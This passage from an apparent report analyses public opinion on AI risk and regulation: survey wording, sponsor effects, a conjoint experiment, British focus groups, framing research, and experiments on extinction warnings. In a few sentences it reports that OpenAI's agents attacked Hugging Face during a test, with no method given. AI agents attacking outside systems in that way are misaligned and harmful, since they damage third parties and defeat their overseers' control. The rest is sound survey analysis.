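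People form some of their answers on the spot. The institute's June survey described the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal office that tests AI models, and asked whether Congress should establish it in law. Most respondents had probably never heard of it, yet about 80% took a side, with 64% in favor. Their responses may partly reflect their attitude to government oversight, but a different description could easily have changed the answers.

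The way a poll describes AI may also affect the answers. In early 2023, Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and found that 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. A few months later, Rethink Priorities found that 48% did. Rethink Priorities wasn't sure why the results differed so much, but suggested that Monmouth's description may have made people think of hostile machines. Its own poll also offered more answer options on either side of neutral, which may explain part of the gap.

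### The AI Policy Institute's forced choices

In most of the main questions of its June survey, the institute made respondents choose between two policies. The table gives the topline results, with the more popular option's share first. The rest of each group was not sure.

| More popular option | Alternative | All (%) | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Independents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
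| Guardrails | No regulation | 78–8 | 82–7 | 77–9 | 74–8 |
| Guardrails | Ban on more powerful AI | 66–21 | 64–26 | 69–18 | 66–19 |
| Ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63–17 | 73–11 | 56–24 | 60–17 |
| Focus on safety review | Focus on AI opportunity | 69–19 | 74–18 | 62–23 | 70–16 |
| Formal review before release | Light-touch oversight | 68–20 | 76–15 | 64–24 | 63–23 |
| Required government review | Voluntary review | 65–22 | 70–19 | 62–24 | 62–22 |
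| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62–24 | 67–23 | 61–25 | 57–25 |
| Keeping AI from America's enemies | Freedom for developers to innovate | 71–17 | 77–15 | 74–15 | 63–21 |
| Local data centers, with AI guardrails | Local data centers, no AI rules | 73–6 | 72–8 | 76–6 | 71–5 |
| Local data centers, with AI guardrails | No new local data centers | 47–38 | 44–44 | 54–29 | 42–41 |
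| No new local data centers | Local data centers, no AI rules | 57–21 | 63–19 | 49–30 | 59–14 |

"No regulation" meant users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity and developers would face no additional rules. Under "guardrails", developers would have to adopt safety and security measures for their most advanced models, including some to stop people from using AI to make bioweapons and to stop AI from evading human control. The ban would last until research proved more powerful systems safe.

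Respondents who must choose between two policies can't simply agree with both. Support for a policy then depends on the alternative. The share of voters choosing a ban on more powerful AI fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative was guardrails. Support for keeping new data centers out of the respondent's community also fell, from 57% to 38%, when the alternative changed.

Whoever writes the options in a forced-choice question still influences the answers. The institute wrote the questionnaire and reviewed it internally. It says it measured policy preferences mainly through forced choices, with each option paired against its strongest objection. But the three questions about guardrails, a ban and no regulation mention no downside of guardrails, while the guardrails option names bioweapons and loss of human control as dangers it would address. An opponent of new rules would be unlikely to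 describe the alternative as "no regulation", and might instead have proposed enforcing existing laws or relying on lawsuits against developers.

Oversight had a smaller lead when the institute offered an alternative milder than no regulation. It led no regulation by 70 points, voluntary review by 43 and company-led standards by 38. The question about standards also included the industry's argument that AI companies understand the technology best. The two smaller leads are still large, and they are better evidence of how the public would divide in a real political argument.

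Question order may have mattered too. If respondents saw the questions in the order listed in the toplines, they had read about cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of control several times before choosing between guardrails and no regulation.

When the only options were a ban and no regulation, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban. That 17-point gap is wider than the 11-point gap on export controls, which the institute calls the largest in the study when it describes partisan differences as negligible. The institute also says in a heading that Republican support was above 65% for every oversight measure tested, but 62% of Republicans chose required review, 61% chose government-led standards and 49% supported shared international standards. More Republicans favored each of these three measures than opposed it, so the general finding of support in both parties stands.

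The survey contradicts the Wisconsin and Annenberg results on age, in which the youngest adults were the most pessimistic. Here 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and over. The institute asked people to weigh excitement about AI's growth against concern about its risks, which is different from asking whether AI will do harm. Its young respondents may also have been unusual, since they were likely voters drawn from opt-in panels.

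The institute's earlier polls suggest that the share of Americans who want no regulation has been small for some time. It was 7% in January 2025, according to Public Citizen's collection, and 8% in June 2026. In August 2023, 82% didn't trust technology executives to regulate themselves, but only 56% supported a federal agency for AI. In September 2023, 63% said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. In 2026, 82% opposed building smarter-than-human AI without proof of control, but this doesn't show a rise in opposition, because the later statement would permit such AI once companies could control it.

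### An experiment with randomly assembled proposals

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random. This method depends less on how a pollster describes each side. They surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025. Each proposal had a purpose (protecting people from AI harms or promoting technological innovation), a regulator (government authorities or technology firms) and a level (national or international). Respondents saw nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

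Random assignment separates the effect of a proposal's purpose from the effects of its other features, such as its sponsor. If every safety proposal came from a government and every innovation proposal came from a technology firm, a preference for the safety proposals could reflect support for either safety or government. With random assignment, about half of each kind come from governments and half from firms. The other features also balance out, so any difference in how often people choose safety and innovation proposals is the effect of purpose alone.

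Across the seven countries, giving a proposal a safety purpose raised its chance of being chosen by 12.5 percentage points. Putting technology firms in charge lowered that chance by 2.9 points, and regulating internationally raised it by the same amount.

The 12.5 points understate how often safety won a direct contest. In about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose couldn't affect the choice. Safety proposals won about 56% of the time overall, and those that faced another safety proposal must have won half the time on average. To reach 56% overall, safety proposals must have beaten innovation proposals about 61% of the time:

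0.5 + (0.125 / 2) / 0.57 ≈ 0.61

The same calculation gives 65% for the United States. In the AI Policy Institute's question about safety review and AI opportunity, 78% of those who took a side chose safety review. Americans preferred safety in both studies, but by a much smaller margin when the options were short and neutral. Part of the difference may also come from careless respondents, whose random clicks pull conjoint results towards 50%.

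The table shows the effect of each feature in percentage points, by country.

| Country | Safety instead of innovation | Technology firms instead of government | International instead of national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | −5.2 | +3.4 |
| Germany | +21.0 | −5.7 | +4.2 |
| United States | +16.8 | −2.8 | +0.4 |
| South Africa | +14.2 | +3.0 | +7.0 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | +2.6 | +4.6 |
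| India | +3.0 | −1.6 | +5.4 |
| China | +1.3 | −10.5 | −4.0 |

In India and China, the preference for safety was too small to rule out chance. The Indian estimate is also imprecise, because the sample included so few people with little schooling that some of their answers counted about 17 times as much as the average. Chinese respondents cared much more about who regulates and preferred national rules, while Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules.

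Many respondents seem to have had weak views or paid little attention. In an attention check, respondents had to ignore a question about news sources and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". Overall, 39% failed, and the rate among Americans was 43.5%. Respondents also picked the first proposal in a pair 55.8% of the time, so a proposal's position on the screen mattered almost as much as its purpose. Proposals were placed at random, which keeps this habit from biasing the estimates, and the results were slightly stronger among people who passed the check.

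The preference for safety stayed about the same throughout the survey, but the preference for government over firms was close to zero in the first set of tasks and appeared in the later ones. This suggests that some people formed their view of who should regulate while answering.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the US approach, which emphasizes innovation, firms and national rules, is the least consistent with public preferences. For Americans, there is strong evidence of a mismatch on the purpose of regulation, weak evidence on who should regulate, and none on whether rules should be national or international.

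The experiment is also weak evidence about views on catastrophic risk. "AI harms" at work or in policing would mean harms such as lost jobs and biased surveillance. Warfare comes closer, but its introduction mentioned arms races and human responsibility, not extinction. Respondents also couldn't choose no regulation. In a separate question, Americans rated the statement that AI requires regulation 5.4 out of 7 on average. Across all countries, seeing AI as a risk only weakly predicted support for regulation, with a correlation of 0.11.

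### A possible cause of extinction and the most likely one

In April 2023, Americans' apparent belief in extinction from AI ranged from 44% to 4%, depending on the question. YouGov set no time limit, and 17% called extinction from AI "very likely" and 27% "somewhat likely". Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 adults that month and did set time limits. It estimated that 22% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years and 9% within 10 years. When it asked people to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction from a list, only 4% picked AI. Nuclear war came first with 42% and climate change second, and an asteroid impact and a pandemic also ranked above AI.

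People outside the 4% may still have considered AI a danger. Someone who thought AI had a 20% chance of ending humanity and nuclear war a 30% chance would have picked nuclear war. But mentioning only AI in a question encourages people to take the risk seriously, and their answers don't show whether they would want the government to deal with something else first.

People may also hide their real views for fear of seeming foolish. To check, Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess what percentage of Americans thought extinction within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18%, twice the share who said they thought so themselves. That could mean some people understated their own fears, or that they overestimated other people's.

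The ranking of causes dates from shortly after the release of ChatGPT, and AI might place higher today. The closest recent counterpart is a 2026 poll reported by Jain, which covered political issues rather than causes. In that poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% listed AI among their top two issues.

### Who pays for the poll

Two organisations polled American voters in November 2025 about whether federal rules should replace state AI laws, and their results seem to conflict. TechNet reported that 75% wanted a single national AI policy. In a YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, 57% opposed Congress blocking state AI laws through "a military spending bill" and 19% favored it.

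Both organisations had a position on preemption. TechNet's members would find one national rulebook easier to follow than fifty state ones. Toscano and Stone (2026), of the Institute for Family Studies, wrote in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* that Republican leaders had tried to "jam" preemption into must-pass bills.

The wording of each poll favored its sponsor. According to TechNet (2025), respondents first said how concerned they were that adversaries like China could be winning the AI race. They then saw a statement that gave a reason why a single national standard was important. In TechNet's summary, 69% believed it was important so that AI startups and entrepreneurs could compete. The other poll attached preemption to a spending bill, and some people may have objected to that tactic more than to a national standard.

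The results are also compatible. When the AI Policy Institute offered a middle option, 50% wanted states to regulate AI until Congress passes a law, and another 20% wanted states to be free to set their own rules. Someone who chose the middle option could honestly tell TechNet that they want a national policy and tell YouGov that Congress shouldn't block state laws now. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), which had no stake in the dispute, also found that many more people favored federal than state leadership on AI rules. That fits a public that wants national rules but wants to keep state rules until national ones exist.

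Majorities against preemption were even larger when the question mentioned child safety. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, commissioned a poll in May 2025 on a proposed ban on state AI laws. Its founder called such a ban "irresponsible and indefensible" in *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*. Nearly three in five likely voters opposed a moratorium on state AI regulation, according to Public Citizen's collection, but 81% agreed that Congress should not stop states from protecting children's safety and privacy online. The difference of more than 20 points probably comes from both the mention of children and the agree/disagree format.

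A sponsor can matter very little to results on general attitudes. The AI Policy Institute has a clear interest in the outcome, and its *New Polling* (2026) presented a survey of congressional districts as evidence that voters "want lawmakers to act". Yet the survey found that 56% of voters were more concerned than excited about AI, close to the 52% that Pew Research Center (2026) found among all adults the same month. The institute found more excitement, 18% compared with Pew's 9%, probably because Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did.

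The differences are larger on international cooperation. The institute found 55% in favor of working with other countries on shared AI safety standards and 26% against. A month earlier, Fox News (2026) asked voters to choose between coordinating AI regulation with other countries and acting independently, and they split about evenly. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment also found no clear preference among Americans. The institute gave respondents the opponents' case, including competition with China, but they could support cooperation without giving up independent action. The 55% therefore probably overstates how many Americans would choose cooperation over acting independently.

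Sponsors seem to affect results mainly through the questions they choose. TechNet's poll asked about a single national policy, which could be strict, so it doesn't show that voters want weak rules. The Gallup poll that found 80% support for safety rules had a co-sponsor that wants the United States to stay ahead in AI, so large majorities for regulation don't appear only in polls by groups that campaign for it.

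Advocates also choose which polls to publicise. In April 2026 Public Citizen, a consumer group that favors strict regulation, published a collection of dozens of poll results. It included the 57% against preemption but not TechNet's 75% for a national policy. The collection concludes that voters "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment", but most of the polls it lists show only that respondents support safety tests, stricter rules or slower development. Two months later, when respondents to an AI Policy Institute poll had to choose between guardrails and a ban on more powerful AI, they preferred guardrails by three to one.

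## How people describe the danger and the rules in their own words

Open-ended questions avoid some problems with poll wording because the pollster doesn't suggest a danger. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 US adults from June 9 to 15, 2025, 57% rated AI's risks for society as high or very high (*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, 2025). Pew asked these people for their main reason. The most common answer, from 27%, was that AI would erode human abilities and relationships, for example by making people lazy or less able to think critically. Another 18% wrote about the accuracy of information, 17% about people's ability to control AI, and 11% about crime and other malicious uses. Job loss was named by 9%, according to New Space Economy (2025).

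The 17% who wrote about control make up about 10% of all adults (0.57 × 0.17 ≈ 0.10). Two months later, 58% of adults told Reuters and Ipsos they feared that AI could risk the future of humankind. So most people who accept that possibility when a pollster raises it don't think of it as the first danger.

People may still fear a danger they didn't mention, since Pew recorded only each person's main reason. For example, few people gave job loss as their main reason, yet 56% of Americans were highly concerned about it when Pew asked directly, according to Wiblin, a podcast host who interviewed Pew's Eileen Yam about the center's AI surveys.

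Pew Research Center quotes a man in his sixties who worried about slow lawmaking rather than a machine that resists its operators. He wrote that "society will be too slow to regulate and control AI" and expected the technology to advance faster than anyone could foresee its effects, which would make it very hard to pass laws in time. He saw regulation as protection from upheaval but was pessimistic about getting it.

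Stone (2026), in *The UK AI Compass*, asked British adults how they would explain AI to a friend who knew little about it, then sorted the metaphors in their answers. About 24% described AI as something like a brain or a person, 22% as a machine or tool, 11% in terms of myth or science fiction, and 8% as fake. The science-fiction answers included "You're playing with fire. Terminator." and the milder "It is not sentient. Yet."

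Descriptions of this survey give its sample as either 2,911 or 2,774 people, and both figures are correct. YouGov questioned 2,911 adults between November 27 and December 19, 2025. *What the UK public thinks about AI*, the web version of Diffusion's report, explains that the weighting excluded people who preferred not to state their ethnicity or education. That left 2,774, with a reported margin of error of 2.7 points.

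### Inevitable progress and unavoidable apocalypse

Much of the imagery people use to describe an AI disaster comes from films. Yam told Wiblin that a notable share of Pew's open-ended answers mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but that she couldn't remember any film about a sinister smartphone. The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how people reason about social issues, thinks such imagery weakens public demand for rules.

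A FrameWorks team leader wrote in The Contrarian that Americans think about AI through two mindsets, "utopic progress" and "unavoidable apocalypse". People with the first mindset expect AI to make life easier and see little reason to restrain it, while people with the second expect it to overpower humanity whatever anyone does. The same person may switch between the two. Both mindsets make AI seem unstoppable, so a law seems pointless. The article cites Senator Chris Van Hollen, who compared the Senate to a glacier and the risks of AI to a rushing stream. He was complaining about the Senate's slowness, but FrameWorks fears that listeners will conclude no law can catch up.

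FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for campaigners, adds that this way of talking hides the people who design, sell and use AI systems. Harm then seems inevitable instead of the result of someone's decision, and regulation seems less necessary and less legitimate. In *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI*, Conklin, L'Hôte and colleagues (2021) reported from interviews about policing, child welfare and health care that Americans set AI against humankind and fixated on robot takeovers. They were open to some government action but focused more on punishing "bad actors" than on regulating the industry.

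FrameWorks tested its ideas further between 2022 and 2024. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports 8,255 participants in total, about 95% of whom took part in online survey experiments. Researchers interviewed 50 people individually over Zoom in December 2022 and another 50 in August 2024. In August 2023 they held six "peer discourse sessions", two-hour group discussions with six people each.

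Each interview began with open questions about AI and its effects on society. The interviewer then presented a metaphor or an example, such as comparing AI to an amplifier, and asked more questions to see whether it changed how the person thought. In the group sessions, participants discussed explanations with one another, which let the researchers see whether people would use an idea in conversation.

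The researchers infer a mindset from patterns of reasoning that recur across these conversations, including assumptions that nobody states outright. If several people say robots will take over, and none mentions a company or a law when asked what could happen next, a researcher might infer that they see AI as a force with its own direction. For the surveys, FrameWorks wrote statements expressing each mindset's core assumptions and measured how strongly people agreed.

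This method can reveal assumptions that a direct question would miss, but it depends heavily on interpretation. Someone who mentions *The Terminator* may be joking or using the only example they know. The research also provides little evidence about catastrophe, because the examples in the group sessions and the messages in the surveys concerned bias, such as an insurer's algorithm that underestimates how much care Black patients need. People may have brought up robot takeovers unprompted, but that doesn't show what they would want a government to do about one.

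Other evidence suggests that apocalyptic talk and demand for rules can go together. Stone divided British adults into six groups by their attitudes to AI. Among the "Alarmed Populists", about a fifth of adults, 18% used the language of myth and science fiction, the highest share of any group. At least 94% of the group wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, compared with 85% of the public, and 57% had signed a petition in the past year, but only 3% trusted the government to control AI. Most people in the group didn't use apocalyptic language, so these figures can't show what those who did use it wanted. But they suggest that fatalism may reduce people's confidence that rules will work more than it reduces their wish for rules.

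### What people in five British focus groups feared and wanted

Stone also led five online focus groups between April 13 and 17, 2026, with 48 participants. Each group had 8 to 12 people and lasted two hours. Four matched attitude groups from the survey: the Alarmed Populists, the "Uncertain Middle", the "Hopeful Regulators" and the "Pragmatic Sceptics". The fifth consisted of women in constituencies Labour held by a narrow margin who were considering leaving the party. The "Market Optimists", who are the keenest on AI, and the "Disengaged Traditionalists", who are mostly over 55 and rarely use it, had no session of their own. Together they make up 40% of British adults, so the sessions probably included too few people who like AI or hardly think about it.

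Participants mostly talked about harms they had already encountered. Dionne, a jobseeker (all names are pseudonyms), said she received a rejection before she had finished submitting an application, and concluded that AI had made the decision. Stephen, a retiree, described his 83-year-old father, who can't read or write and struggles with the automated phone system at his doctor's surgery. Others worried about fake images, about prices based on how much a company thinks each customer will pay, and about who is responsible when a doctor acts on a chatbot's mistake.

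Some did speak of disaster. Rashid, another retiree, compared AI to "a God that could destroy our whole society". But in one session, held three months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, three people rejected the idea of losing control of AI. Kirstie called it "scaremongering" and compared it to the fears about computers around the year 2000. Freya said that people could "pull the plug out and it's gone". Dionne thought the idea of people becoming prisoners of AI was silly.

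Freya's answer is a problem for FrameWorks' argument. FrameWorks wants people to believe that humans control AI, because a law then seems possible. But Freya dismissed the danger because she believed this, so the same belief can also make a law seem unnecessary.

Participants who assigned blame mostly blamed the rich and the technology companies. Asked who would benefit from AI, Mira said, "Not us. Just the billionaires." Kirstie expected companies to make ordinary people reliant on AI and then cut corners and save on salaries. Rory, who runs a children's mental health service, said the technology industry had written the Labour government's position on AI. In the survey, 68% also thought AI would mainly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations.

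Participants wanted an independent regulator. Margaret, a retiree, didn't trust the government to regulate AI on its own, but said it should "bring in experts and give them the power to act for us". In the survey, 78% wanted the government to have powers to investigate, audit and halt risky AI systems, while 10% preferred to trust companies to manage safety voluntarily. Since 85% wanted stronger laws and 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI, at least 65% of British adults held both views. A regulator independent of ministers and companies would partly resolve that conflict.

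Stone also classified participants by whether they thought government or other institutions could still act on AI. Thirteen thought so, nine did not, and 26 expressed both views. Reasoning that began with ChatGPT or robots tended to end in dread and resignation, while reasoning that began with the rich and powerful more often ended in demands for action. This supports FrameWorks' advice to talk about people and companies instead of machines. However, Stone led the discussions, traced the reasoning and classified the participants, with an AI model as a cross-check. Nine people are also a small sample for a theory of resignation.

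A sample of 48 is good for discovering which views exist but poor for measuring how common they are. If one adult in 20 held a view, a random sample of that size would have a 91% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁴⁸ ≈ 0.91). The nine resigned participants were 19% of the total, but even with random selection the margin of error would be about 11 points either way, and the recruiters instead chose people to fit particular profiles. People in a group also influence one another, so three objections in one room are weaker evidence that a view is common than three in separate interviews.

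Diffusion nevertheless presents rejecting extinction talk as the typical reaction. Its own survey casts doubt on this, since at least a third of respondents were extremely concerned about nuclear risk from AI. The groups help explain why some people dismiss extreme risks, but they can't show that most people do.

A citizens' assembly or public dialogue could test whether doubts like Freya's last, because it gives ordinary people information and time before asking for their views. *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Seaman, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026) describes a British dialogue, but its topic was the skills people need, not extreme risks. Diffusion argues that such events attract people already inclined to take part and can deepen cynicism if officials ignore the results.

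### Comparisons with cigarettes, aircraft and films

People often explain what they want from AI rules by comparing AI to something familiar. Pollsters and experts do the same, and each comparison suggests a different response.

| Comparison | Who made it | Response it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarette packets and food labels | Gary, a British focus-group participant | Compulsory labels on AI-generated images |
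| Plumbing | Rory | Inspection, with the power to switch systems off |
| Aircraft | Diffusion, discussing a proposal by Deepak, an engineer in the focus groups | Required tests, public incident reports and withdrawal after harm |
| Medicines | Rethink Priorities, in a poll question | Official approval before sale |
| Pandemics and nuclear war | The Statement on AI Risk | High priority for governments, but no particular rule |
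| Computer fears around the year 2000 | Kirstie | No new rule |
| *The Terminator* | Some of Pew's respondents | A ban, an off switch or resignation |

Several of these responses would do little about a catastrophe. Labels help people recognize fake images, but they wouldn't stop an agent from breaking into a company's network. Aviation has become safer partly because investigators learn from crashes. Deepak's proposal would likewise have a regulator withdraw a system after verified harm, but this works only if society can survive the first accident. For irreversible harm, the useful part of his proposal is the testing.

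The comparison with medicines fits irreversible harm better, because medicines must be approved before they are sold. But it assumes that tests can find the danger in advance and that the danger begins only once the product is sold. The second assumption can fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

Kirstie's comparison with the year 2000 scare can support either side. She remembered it as coming to nothing, but governments and companies had spent years repairing their computers beforehand.

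Comparisons with films can direct attention to the wrong target. According to The Contrarian, American policymakers likened the agents that attacked Hugging Face to the machines in *Terminator 2*. FrameWorks' team leader argued that this encourages people to think about punishing the agents or keeping them out, instead of examining the companies that build them. FrameWorks prefers to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data and uses them to make predictions or support decisions. That definition suits a program that scores loan applications, but it would not prepare listeners well for agents that carry out a long attack with little supervision.

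Diffusion argues that comparing AI to a machine makes regulation seem natural, since engineers can redesign a machine or switch it off, while comparing it to a brain makes regulation harder to imagine. But the brain comparison doesn't necessarily have that effect, since governments license doctors and drivers, and someone who thinks of AI as an unqualified doctor might well want it licensed too.

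### What people mean by "out of control"

People who say AI is out of control have different dangers in mind. The man in his sixties who answered Pew's survey meant that lawmakers would fall behind. Kirstie dismissed the idea that AI could escape human control, but feared becoming dependent on companies that would take advantage of it. Yam connected control with everyday choice. She told Wiblin that people knowingly used the internet and smartphones, but often can't tell when they are dealing with AI. Pew found that 61% of Americans wanted more control over AI's role in their lives. Rashid's image of a destructive God comes closest to what researchers mean by loss of control.

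Fear of losing a job seems to be mostly separate from fear of losing control of AI, since Pew's researchers counted the two separately. Distrust of companies and governments is harder to separate from the fear of losing control. People who expect companies to be reckless and officials to be slow have a reason to think AI will escape control, even if they have never considered whether a machine could resist being switched off.

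The Reuters/Ipsos question about AI getting out of control also mentioned a risk to the future of humankind. Someone who was only annoyed with technology companies would have little reason to say yes, so the yes answers show that respondents take an extreme outcome seriously. But they could have had different causes in mind, including a reckless company, a war or a machine with goals of its own, so their answers don't show that they expect machines to take over.

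Large fines and independent inspectors might reassure someone who mainly distrusts companies, but someone who fears the machines themselves may want limits on what companies can build at all. A regulator with the power to shut systems down would appeal to both, which may be one reason the idea was so popular in Britain. That power would protect against a machine that resists its operators only if the shutdown worked. Freya assumed it would, while Rory worried that nobody yet had the legal power to order one.

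## Experiments on warnings of catastrophe

The FrameWorks Institute worries that apocalyptic talk makes people give up on regulation, yet the most alarmed group in Stone's British survey wanted regulation more than the public as a whole did. Neither shows the effect of a warning itself, because people who remember such warnings may already have been anxious about technology. Similarly, if polls find that people who have read about extinction are more supportive of regulation, the reading may have increased their support, or an interest in regulation may have led them to read about extinction.

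An experiment randomly assigns who sees the warning, just as Lundgren and Tallberg randomly assigned what each proposal contained. The people who see the warning and those who don't will then be alike on average, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the warning is the likely cause. The result holds for that message and those people at that time. The experiment can't measure the effect of years of news coverage, because both groups have already seen it.

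### What alarming headlines did

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three such experiments with a total of 10,800 people recruited online. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

Three groups each read five headlines with a few lines of text. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

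Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits in up to three ways. "Capability" was how likely they thought AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" something, "likelihood" was the chance of it happening within ten years, and "impact" was how much it would matter if it did. The capability question mixes whether AI will cause something with whether it could, so the researchers added the other two questions after the first study. The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings.

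| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
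| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the headlines did nothing, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. The adjustment for multiple tests is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of the 69 tests would on average fall below 0.05 by chance (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5).

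The warnings made people think AI was slightly more capable of causing an existential disaster. Ratings rose by 0.28 on a five-point scale, which is 7% of the scale's range. On the ten-point scale, the rise was about 3% of the range and could be due to chance. Some of the effect may come from reading anything about AI, since the control group read nothing.

Even after reading about existential threats, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of both kinds of risk about equally. That is surprising if they understood "existential" to mean the end of humanity, which should matter more than harms such as biased software. Perhaps a ten-point scale leaves too little room above "very serious", or perhaps participants didn't imagine humanity actually ending.

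The first study included a question about a petition for responsible AI development, and the second included questions about support for AI policies, but the article reports results only for the risk ratings. These results show that a warning can raise belief in the danger, but not whether it increases support for regulation.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Hoes and Gilardi designed the experiments to test the common complaint that extinction warnings draw attention away from the damage AI already does. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in a critical response titled *Big bang, low bar*, urged readers to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

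Among individual readers, the evidence is mostly against the complaint. In six of the seven comparisons of immediate risks, ratings rose slightly after people read about existential threats. The exception was in the second study, where the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points, just short of significance after adjustment. The third study didn't repeat the result. Its p-value before adjustment was 0.45, which implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely in that sample.

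The two results differ by more than chance would usually produce. Half of the second study's participants were British, while all of the third study's were American. Participants in the second study also rated just one randomly chosen statement about each kind of risk, while those in the third rated every statement. Either difference could help explain the gap. In *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, a University of Zurich press release about the research, Hoes cautiously concluded that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

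But critics are mostly concerned with institutions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) divides their argument into two premises. The first is that talk of extinction has four effects: it increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write proposals about future AI. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. An experiment on individual readers does not test any of these four effects.

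Results for individuals may not hold for legislators or editors, who face a trade-off that survey participants don't. A participant can rate both extinction and biased software nine out of ten, but a legislative committee that spends an afternoon on extinction can't spend it on biased software, and a newspaper has limited space on its front page. Hoes and Gilardi did ask for rankings, which force a choice, in the first two studies, but the article concentrates on the ratings.

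Swoboda and colleagues also find the institutional version of the argument weak. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the growing concern about extinction. Executives were prominent signatories of the Statement on AI Risk, but so were academics and others with no stake in the companies. One of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme AI risks.

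Governments have varied in how much weight they give to extreme risks and present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as extreme risks. At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with extreme dangers and one with democracy, rights and fairness. The House of Lords later called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Legislators evidently knew that such fears could be a distraction, which is some protection against it. A proper test would compare the number of bills, hearings and articles on present harms with the number that would have appeared without the extinction debate, which is very hard to estimate.

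### Jobs and children against extinction

Campaigners also want to know which warning makes people act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages of similar length on 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

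The study used maximum difference scaling. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen at random from a set of 18. For each question, they picked the message most likely and the one least likely to make them take a step such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each respondent therefore saw a given message about three times (15 × 4 / 18 ≈ 3.3), alongside different messages. A message's score depends on how often respondents picked it as most likely and how often as least likely.

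Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by the three about children, which had similar scores. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Existential risk had the lowest average and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Mental health also scored badly, mainly because of one message about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt reality.

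Trippenbach and colleagues call existential risk messaging "ineffective", but their method can't show that. Every question produces one best and one worst choice, so the scores must balance around zero, and some messages will fall below zero even if all 18 make people more likely to act. The test also had no control group that saw no message, so it can't show how much any message changed willingness to act. It does show that an organisation with room for only one message would probably do better with a message about jobs than one about extinction.

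The result for weapons also matters because SB 53 treats help with such weapons as a catastrophic risk. Messages about them did especially well with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about human extinction were weak, but the test gives little reason to think that Americans ignore every warning of mass death.

The authors work in communications and advocacy, at the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they would not have wished for the low score for extinction. But the result supports the kind of campaign they recommend, in which campaigners start with jobs and children and then press for audits, safety testing and liability rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit that such a campaign might win only age limits on chatbots.

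Respondents also only said what would make them act. Nobody checked whether they signed or wrote anything, so a theme that did best in a comparison of messages could still produce few letters to Congress. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, and they tended to see retraining as their own responsibility.

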